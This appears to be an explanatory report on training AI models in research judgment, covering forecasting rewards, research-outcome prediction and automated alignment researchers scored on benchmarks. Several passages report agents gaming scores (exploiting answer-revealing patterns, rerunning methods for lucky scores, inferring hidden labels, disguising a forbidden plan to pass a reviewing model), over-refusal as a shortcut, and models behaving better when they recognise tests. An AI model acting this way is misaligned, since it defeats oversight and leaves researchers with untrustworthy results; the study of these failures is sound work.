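People can also divide the work themselves. The jailbreak runs suggest that giving agents different starting ideas isn't enough if they can abandon them, so a research manager might reserve a fixed share of computing for each direction. Fixed shares would waste effort on a benchmark where one method is clearly ahead, but they make more sense when each experiment takes weeks and nobody knows which approach will work. The manager's list of directions would reflect the field's existing assumptions, so some of the computing should go to directions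 that aren't on it.

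## Can predictions that later resolve train research judgment?

A research manager who divides computing power among several directions is in effect forecasting which of them will work. This forecasting is one part of research judgment, and it has an advantage as a training target because once someone runs the experiment, the trainer can score the forecast against the result without relying on a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

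### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose an agent gives an event the probability p, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)², so lower is better, and trainers use its negative as the reward. If the event's true chance is q, the agent's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for predicting 0.7, 0.25 for predicting 0.5, and 0.30 for predicting 1. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest probability gets the best average score. Many plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, for example, it would average 0.42 for predicting 0.7 and only 0.30 for predicting 1, so the agent would learn to exaggerate.

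The log score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. An agent that gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum loss is 1, and 4.6 under the log score, where the loss has no maximum.

Proper scoring rules also avoid a problem with training on findable answers, where a wild guess scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. Under the Brier score, an agent that doesn't know can say 50% and lose 0.25, while an agent that is certain and wrong loses 1. The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance on which questions the agent should be cautious, which was the hard part of teaching agents to abstain.

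But the score favors the accurate forecast only on average. An event with a true chance of 0.7 fails to happen 30% of the time, and in those cases a forecast of 0.3 scores better than one of 0.7. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise matters by replacing the answers to school mathematics problems with weighted coin flips. An answer of 60, for example, became 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. In one run, the model did about as well as when it trained on the true answers, but in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

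Levy's remedy was to train on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes. This removes the randomness of individual outcomes, but the model then learns to reproduce the market's prices, including their errors. It also requires heavily traded markets, and Levy used the 512 with the most trading. Alignment questions are unlikely to attract that much trading.

### Training on world events

Most of the experiments use news, which supplies thousands of questions that resolve within weeks. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and then on about 100,000 generated questions. The model received headlines from before each forecast date and saw each question only once, because repetition would let it memorise the outcomes.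 On 1,265 later questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when the team combined seven forecasts per question. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap to the market.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the log score on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model had almost no skill on these questions before training, which makes a large percentage gain easier. On the same questions, its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by half. On 500 questions the team generated, the Brier score improved by 19%.

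The 2025 study's three lead authors and *Future-as-Label*'s four authors all work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generates such questions. They have a commercial interest in the method, although they have released the later study's data and model.

Academic researchers without that interest have also found gains. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Their model gives an answer and its probability of being right. If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right and it reports c, it scores c² on average under their version of the Brier score. A guess with a 10% chance therefore scores 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.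 A model trained on this score alone gave that "Unknown" answer about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer, which raises the value of the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose. A trainer would probably want this change for research too, because an unlikely idea can be the most valuable one.

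Their 8-billion-parameter model also became better calibrated on SimpleQA and two other tests unrelated to forecasting. But training only on short-answer questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The team also left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them, so the results don't show whether better calibration on short answers would carry over to a long report.

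*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Georgia Tech and Amazon, is the experiment closest to the training of deep-research agents. It had an agent run its own searches of a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts to score. On a test with two or more options per question, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, while a version trained on one date per event reached 0.668. This form of the Brier score adds up the errors over all options and can reach 2.

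Ye and colleagues then tested finding evidence separately from weighing it. They saved the articles the agent had found before and after training and gave them to models that couldn't search. The articles found after training improved these models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, and it scored better by 0.035 even with no articles. Training had mainly taught the agent to state better probabilities. Some of that improvement came from weighing evidence better, the skill that retrieval-verified training neglects, but more than half may reflect better default guesses.

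### Why the usual algorithm makes forecasts overconfident

A team that reused DR Tulu's training algorithm unchanged would probably get overconfident forecasts. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes training aim at the wrong probabilities. If outcome k has true probability qₖ, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the attempts' scores when k happens, training aims for probabilities proportional to

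qₖ ÷ σₖ

instead of qₖ.

Suppose an event is 90% likely, and half the attempts give it a probability of 0.85 while the other half give 0.95. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0225 and 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.7225 and 0.9025, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the rare, heavy penalty nine times as much as the common, light one. The weights become 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 for the event happening and 0.1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 1.1 for it not happening, so training pushes the forecast toward 90 ÷ 91.1, or about 99%.

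This happened in the 2025 Polymarket study. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or mixed English with Chinese until the team added penalties for this. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probability scores steadily worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the agent rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

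The remedy is simple. All four teams trained their main models without the division, as Yang and colleagues did in their abstention experiments.

### Training on research results

Wen and colleagues applied the same principle to AI research. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, both from the same paper and compared on at least three benchmarks, and labelled the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks as the winner. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 labelled pairs, training it directly on the right answers instead of by trial and error. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs that included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

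Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%. Other models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as poorly as GPT-4.1 had before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the labels mostly helped GPT-4.1 use what it already knew about recent research.

The team also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 difficult pairs about language models. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best-performing researcher on each topic after the fact gave 27 (60.0%). With only 45 pairs, a difference of seven is weak evidence that the system is better than experts. The majority vote's low score is stronger evidence that experts find the task hard, which matters because people would otherwise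 supply these judgments.

The system's training data might have included published ideas, so Wen and colleagues also tested it on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. Each compared a new prompting method, proposed by a person or a language model, with its baseline. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Even so, a forecaster that was right 64% of the time would save a lot of effort, since testing each of these ideas had taken experts 103 hours on average.

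### What the system's accuracy depends on

A model could predict winners from superficial features without understanding why an idea works. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the system's accuracy when a feature pointed to the winner with its accuracy when the feature pointed to the loser. Neither newness nor the names of famous laboratories made a clear difference, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Mathematical complexity often misled the experts but not the system.

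The team then had a language model suggest other features that the system might favour, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. For 34 features, including how complex or specialised an idea was, accuracy fell below 62% when the feature pointed to the loser. No single feature explains the system's success, but the system could be combining many weak ones, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. Some of the features may also be legitimate evidence, if specialised methods tend to win on specialised benchmarks.

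Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the approach with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language-processing benchmarks. They trained one version to give only the answer and used reinforcement learning to train others to write reasons first. Of the versions that write reasons, the table shows the one that did best outside the main test.

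| Test pairs | Untrained model | Trained to answer only | Trained to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 from language processing | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| 705 from other fields | 46.0% (GPT-5) | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| 1,750 supplied by Wen and colleagues | 51.4% (GPT-4.1) | 63.4% | 67.5% |

As in Wen and colleagues' study, an answer counted as wrong if it changed with the order of the ideas, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The trained models clearly learned something, and some of it carried over to pairs that another team had collected. In fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, however, training brought an 8-billion-parameter model only to about GPT-5's level.

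GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in either study that wasn't specially trained for the task, so these results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Those models may not need special training, since GPT-5.4 came within about a point of a specially trained judge at predicting citations.

### Which alignment results could be forecast?

A forecast can resolve only if someone has said in advance what would count as each outcome. The invented question about admitting uncertainty could become "Will the trained model admit that a task is unfinished at least 10 percentage points more often than the untrained one, on these 200 programming tasks?" An agent that said 60% would lose 0.16 if the answer was yes and 0.36 if it was no. Choosing the threshold and the tasks takes research judgment, but the forecaster isn't scored on those choices.

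The table gives some examples, with rough estimates of how long each would take.

| Question | What resolves it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two methods will reduce sycophancy more on a named benchmark? | Running both | Hours to weeks |
| Will a pilot result hold on the full dataset? | A larger experiment | Days to weeks |
| Will another team reproduce a published result? | An independent repeat | Months |
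| Will a company's next model falsely claim success on over 20% of impossible tasks? | Its system card, if the company reports the figure | Months |
| Is a given overall strategy for safe AI sound? | No agreed test | Possibly never |

The most useful training questions may be those where an agent sees a pilot result and predicts what a larger test would show. The agents that wrote the rejected NeurIPS papers abandoned reasonable hypotheses after small tests failed, and practice at these predictions addresses that mistake.

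Trainers can use experiments published after a model's knowledge cutoff, so they don't always have to wait for new results. But each new model has a later cutoff, so they have to keep finding newer experiments.

The supply of questions is probably modest. The 2025 field review included roughly 800 works. If each provided five clear comparisons, which is generous because many are conceptual, there would be 4,000 questions. That is fewer than Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs but more than the 1,028 events that Ye and colleagues used. Like Ye and colleagues, trainers could also use each question more than once, by asking for a forecast from the experiment's design, another after the pilot and a third when half the data are in.

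Automated researchers could produce many more results, including the failed attempts that people rarely publish. The agents that worked on ten alignment failures tested 1,601 methods. If the methods were divided evenly among the failures, comparing every two methods for the same failure would give about 127,000 pairs. But these pairs would cover only ten failures, and many of the methods were variations on one mechanism. A model trained on them might learn little beyond which mechanisms do well on ten benchmarks.

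Testing a forecaster also takes many questions. In the 2025 Polymarket study, the 95% confidence interval for the best model's Brier score was about ±0.0125 with 1,265 questions. With 50 questions of similar difficulty, it would be about ±0.06, more than twice the improvement from training. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a few dozen alignment experiments would still be too few to detect an improvement that small.

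### Leaks, missing failures and bad measurements

More than 40% of the forecasting questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected contained the answer word for word. When they trained the model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. They used a fixed news archive instead of a live search engine because websites update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events.

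Research papers leak results in subtler ways, because researchers write them after seeing how well an idea worked. Wen and colleagues told the model that summarised each idea to leave out the results, and took descriptions of older methods from the papers that introduced them. Mule and colleagues removed leftover results by hand. But their main test mixes papers from different years, so some of the results may have been in the original training data of GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B. An experiment plan written before the first run would be a safer source than a published paper.

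Published pairs also leave out most failures. The losing idea in a paper is usually an established method that was good enough to compare against, so the training data contains few of the poor ideas that a research team would need the model to reject. As one would expect, Wen and colleagues' system did worse on unpublished projects than on published ones (63.6% against 77.0%), though the projects also differed in subject. This gap in the data could persist once a team uses the model, because a team that tests only the ideas the model ranks highly never finds out which of the rejected ones would have worked. Testing a random share of the rejected ideas would correct this, but would require extra experiments.

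Even a prediction that resolves cleanly can resolve to the wrong answer, sometimes because of a clerical error. In Wen and colleagues' data, the most common mistake was recording the wrong direction of success, such as treating a high attack success rate as good for a defence. Human checkers corrected the test pairs, but not the 6,000 training pairs.

A misleading benchmark is worse, since checking against the paper won't reveal the problem. Training on benchmark scores would not have taught a forecaster to rate the novel sycophancy method lower, even though the method did poorly in the separate audit.

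The same problem arises in the example of ten safety tests that share a flaw. If the flaw makes every model pass with probability 0.8, the best forecast for an eleventh test of the same kind is 0.8. An agent that has noticed the flaw and one that trusts the tests could both give that forecast and receive the same reward, though they disagree about whether the model is safe. Training on resolved predictions is therefore no better than the evaluations that resolve them, which is the first condition that Bowkis and colleagues set for any training proxy.

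Conceptual questions may never resolve. A trainer could ask whether most alignment researchers will accept an argument by 2028, but this rewards predicting opinion, as do citation counts used as delayed labels. A trainer could also check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent. For example, if it gives 70% to a claim, it should give 30% to the claim's negation. Consistency is useful, but consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Chandak and colleagues found that their training made long-term forecasts more consistent on such checks, using questions that ran up to 2028.

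### Accurate forecasts without good reasons

Researchers need to know why an approach should work so that they can improve it or notice when the reason no longer applies. Training on outcomes doesn't reliably teach a model to explain this. Wen and colleagues' best system outputs only its choice between two ideas. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had reached the right answer, accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% for training on the labels alone.

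Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, but higher accuracy did not always come with better reasons. One model stopped writing reasons partway through training. When the team penalised short responses, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another learned to give superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. That model was the most accurate on the pairs from other fields and on those from Wen and colleagues, where it scored 67.5%, compared with 61.8% for a version that wrote coherent reasons.

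*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced agents at 30 live Polymarket questions about world events, looking for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Attempts with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. A reward based on these outcomes would therefore have reinforced good and bad reasoning about equally, though the sample covers few events and some of the errors may have been harmless.

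Chai and colleagues therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on a rubric instead. A language-model judge scored the agent's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, without access to the outcomes. On ForecastBench, a separate test with 229 resolved questions, rubric training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one learning algorithm and to 0.176 with GRPO. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better version improved from 0.162 to 0.147, still behind the market's 0.134. The gains varied a lot with the algorithm and the software around the agent, and in one setup without the note-keeping system, rubric training made the Polymarket forecasts worse.

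Developers could therefore also use resolved alignment predictions to compare rubrics. There may be too few predictions to train an agent on directly, but a few hundred could show which rubric produces agents that forecast better. Developers could then use that rubric to reward reasoning on questions that never resolve, if the habits that make for good forecasts about experiments also make for good conceptual arguments. No experiment has tested whether they do, and a judge that doesn't know the outcome could still prefer reasoning that only sounds careful.

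## Which alignment questions can be rewarded by running the experiment?

When an alignment question concerns something researchers can measure, the result of the experiment can serve as the reward. For example, an agent proposes a way to make a model less sycophantic, software trains the model that way, and the reward is how much less often the model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Nobody has to predict the result or grade the agent's reasoning.

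In two 2026 studies, Anthropic scored teams of automated alignment researchers on the results of their experiments. It prompted the agents to search for high-scoring methods but did not use the scores to update their weights. The studies therefore show that usable rewards exist for some alignment questions, but not what an agent would learn from being trained on them. Si and colleagues trained a model on the results of experiments outside alignment, and it ended up proposing mostly two simple changes.

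### From a question to a number

To turn the invented question about admitting uncertainty into a score, a researcher has to choose a behaviour (say, admitting that a program is unfinished), a set of tasks, a rule for recognising the behaviour, and a model to train. The score also needs two reference points, the model's result before training and the best possible result, and a safeguard against trivial solutions, because a model that called every program unfinished would never hide an unfinished one. After that, software can score as many training methods as the agents propose. But the scores only show which method works best for this model on these tasks, which is a narrower question than the original.

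Performance gap recovered (PGR), the score from OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors, has two such reference points: the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, which is the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. If these are 65% and 85%, a method that brings the student to 69.6% has a PGR of (69.6 − 65) ÷ (85 − 65) = 0.23, and one that brings it to 84.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The PGR is negative if the student ends up worse than its supervisor. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. An error of one point in the student's accuracy shifts the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points.

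Calculating PGR also requires correct labels to measure the ceiling and grade the student. Researchers have these labels because they choose tasks that people can already check. But the experiment is meant to represent humans supervising a system whose work they can't check, where nobody could calculate PGR.

### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both open Qwen models. The main task was picking the better of two chatbot replies, where OpenAI's earlier experiment had recovered little of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and achieved a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

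Each agent had its own workspace, the researchers' code for the existing methods, and a forum for sharing results. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which received the student's predictions and returned a PGR. One of the strongest methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the two replies. Wen and colleagues could follow ideas like this, and they say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

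The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. They tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of predictions for the server to score on the test data, so part of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to do best on that data. Results on other data are a better guide to what the agents found.

### Other datasets and a production model

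Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics answers and code, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's summary, the better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

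The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. According to the full study, this method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment and was not the most effective one, so the team does not seem to have tried the top method in production. Anthropic's summary, however, calls it the most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production.

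This method also depended on the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues tested only one way of measuring those preferences and suspect it was too crude. One failed trial is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale. But the failure fits the results on code, and the researchers conclude that their agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

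### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without improving the supervision. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, so the student could ignore its supervisor. Some trained the same method many times and kept the version that scored highest by chance, and others used the returned scores to work out hidden labels. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the data resistant to such tricks but had not predicted these. They disqualified the entries they caught.

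Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. A separate test set did not reliably help. On mathematics and code, the harder questions reserved for testing contained the same revealing patterns, so methods that exploited them still passed. The team therefore ran the main search on chatbot replies, where such shortcuts were harder to find.

Trying many versions and keeping the best inflates a score even if nobody intends to cheat. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above the method's true average. Reinforcement learning makes whatever raised the score more probable, so an agent trained on the score would become more likely to try many versions again on the next project, while an agent that is only prompted would not.

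### Ten failures, with several benchmarks for each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures. The arXiv version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The qualification matters because the study could include only failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

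For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared literature survey and then proposed methods for training a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and its score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the software calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

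The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its arithmetic mean is 57% but its geometric mean is only 40%. A method that closes 50% on all three scores higher, at 50%. If a method brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is 0, regardless of its results on the others.

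Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The lowest figure, for sycophancy, covers widely varying results. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third.

Chen and colleagues surrounded this score with other checks. The table lists the main ones and some problems that could still get through.

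| Check | What it involved | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks | All of them had to improve | A shortcut that works on every benchmark |
| Capability check | Tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions | A drop of up to about 11–13 points |
| Hidden benchmark | A test of the same failure that the agents never saw | Problems that appear only outside such tests |
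| Open-ended audit | One model invented new situations and judged the conversations | Faults that this model does not notice |
| Larger model | The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Problems that appear only in much larger models |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods the team selected for further testing also worked on larger models. In audits using a tool called Petri, the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The audit results are the cleanest evidence in the main study, because the team used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods but made no choices based on the audits.

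Some hidden benchmarks differed more from the visible ones than others did. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads, the hidden test moved from text to agents that use tools. For power seeking, it used other games from the same benchmark. The capability check was also lenient. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the tests were too small for the software to reject these methods.

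### Why one benchmark was not enough

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure. On the benchmark with the negative result, the model did worse than before training.

The team repeated the test on jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. Every group made progress on its own benchmark. But when the researchers tried each group's winning method on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average score stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

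A single benchmark contains many regularities besides the failure it is meant to measure, such as a consistent attack style, format, or way of grading. A method can raise its score by exploiting these without changing the underlying behaviour. Benchmarks from different sources share fewer such regularities, so a method that improves every score is more likely to have changed the behaviour itself.

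But some shortcuts work on every benchmark. For example, a model that refuses most requests will resist most jailbreaks, however they are worded. In the jailbreak experiment, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, while methods that passed the check for excessive refusals closed 28.6%.

The same problem arose when twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on the combined score, compared with 21.6 for the best acceptable version, and beat that version on nine of the ten measures. The researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often. They had set up a check for such refusals in advance because they expected agents to find this shortcut, but they had no similar protection against shortcuts that nobody expected.

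### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas in total, which the team ran under the same rules. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures. On deception, Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human approach closed 20%.

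The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that picking the best from so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the capability check, though a few revisions might have fixed some of those ideas.

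In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the advantage comes mostly from fast, repeated feedback. The result is weaker evidence about research without such feedback, where a good first idea matters more.

### Would a higher score mean a safer model?

A training reward has to rank good attempts as well as bad ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether the benchmark score did this by auditing methods from across the rankings for two failures, prompt injection and deception. On prompt injection, the untrained model's audit score was 8.7 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom of the rankings scored 7.8, one in the middle 2.5, and the winner 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

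Almost all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. With only four methods for each failure, the team can't tell whether gains beyond that point stop or just slow down. If they stop, an agent trained on the score would spend its later training learning to raise benchmark scores without making models safer, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

On deception, the lowest-ranked method slightly improved every benchmark, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. Rewarding benchmark gains could therefore give a small positive reward to a method that does harm.

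The number of experiments is another obstacle. DR Tulu's training used 256 attempts per step. If scoring each attempt took half an hour on one GPU, each step would take 128 GPU-hours, and 4,000 steps would take 512,000 GPU-hours, about 19 times the total for DR Tulu's main run. Trainers could use fewer attempts or shorter experiments, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those failures for this reason.

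Training on the score would probably make cheating more common too, because it would reward any cheating that went undetected. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly for rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed proposals. None of these became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

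### Can empirical work make conceptual work easier to judge?

These studies leave out research that people can evaluate only by argument. Carlsmith thinks automating empirical work could help there too, because experiments can test many of the methods for evaluating conceptual research. If agents could do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, developers could run a very large number of these experiments.

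Developers could keep some recent string theory results out of the training data of a model capable enough to rediscover them. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods such as debate or splitting the problem into parts. Comparing their answers with the known results would show which methods help people judge work beyond their expertise. For forecasting, the known answers could be events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Carlsmith also suggests building a simulated civilisation, having agents argue about its future, and then running the simulation to see who was right.

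Agents could also study how training generalises. If a model trained on problems of difficulty 1 does well at difficulty 2, where people can still check its answers, that is some evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't. Anthropic had a related use in mind for its April study, since a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields could help train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as defining the scope of a research project. The results on code and on the production model suggest that the agents have not yet found one.

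Someone has to do conceptual work to design the system that will automate it, which may make the argument look circular. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do the necessary conceptual work themselves, though he accepts that a major conceptual advance might be needed. He also warns that a model would undermine the evidence about generalisation if it deliberately manipulated its test results.

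### Who decides what the benchmark shows?

Someone still has to judge what success on a benchmark shows about a deployed system, which is one of the two hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider central. Carlsmith concedes part of the point, saying that any adequate case for a system's safety is partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk.

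The August study required many such judgments. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses and decided whether it measured the intended behaviour. They chose small models with plenty of room to improve, so someone would have to decide how well the results apply to a model that has already had extensive safety training. One of the ten failures was concealing uncertainty, which is close to the invented question. The hidden benchmark for that failure switched to science questions, so the result doesn't show whether a model would admit that a long programming task is unfinished.

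The blog version says that an "objective benchmark", rather than a fallible human, determines whether a method works. The arXiv version calls the benchmarks "pre-specified", which is more accurate because people had already made fallible judgments when they chose what to measure.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The model was closer to a deployed system than those in the other experiments. But the agent had optimised for the same audit that measured the result, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

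They did reject versions that showed more awareness of being tested, but the judge looked for signs of this only in the conversation, so a model that recognised the test without saying so could pass. If models behaved better whenever they recognised a test, all these scores could rise together without a matching improvement in ordinary use. The ten safety studies also relied on a shared assumption, which is why they provided little more evidence than a few studies would.

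Some failures have no benchmark yet, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging, and presents the ten benchmarks as measures of common failures. A model could therefore do well on all ten and still have a problem that nobody has looked for.

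The objection weakens Carlsmith's argument but does not defeat it. Some judgments about benchmarks are partly empirical. For example, a company could compare its past models' benchmark scores with the faults users found after release, and stop rewarding agents for benchmarks whose scores had not predicted those faults. Agents could do much of that work. But the comparison would cover only faults people had noticed in earlier models, and someone would still have to decide whether the next model was similar enough for the same benchmarks to apply.

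## What happened when a model was trained to plan alignment research?

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to decide which experiments to run in alignment projects, using expert feedback as the reward. The study directly tests whether developers can reuse the training method on alignment questions, although the expert was another language model.

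### The task and the expert

Ye and Benton collected about 360 proposals for empirical alignment projects from two programmes that train researchers, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They used about 300 for training and 60 for testing. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to leave no design decisions open, and the experiment had to take about a week on a budget of $30,000 a month. The plan also had to explain why this experiment would yield the most information for the time it took.

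Two plans could address the invented question about admitting uncertainty. In one, researchers would train a model on short questions and immediately test it on long programming tasks. In the other, they would first check whether a judge can tell when a model has admitted that a program is unfinished. A researcher could carry out either plan as written, so choosing between them takes research judgment.

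Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the plans in place of the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then gave a score from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined 50 as the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 as the work of a world-class one. The instructions included no criteria specific to the proposal and no results from the project, so the score reflects Opus's general opinion of the plan.

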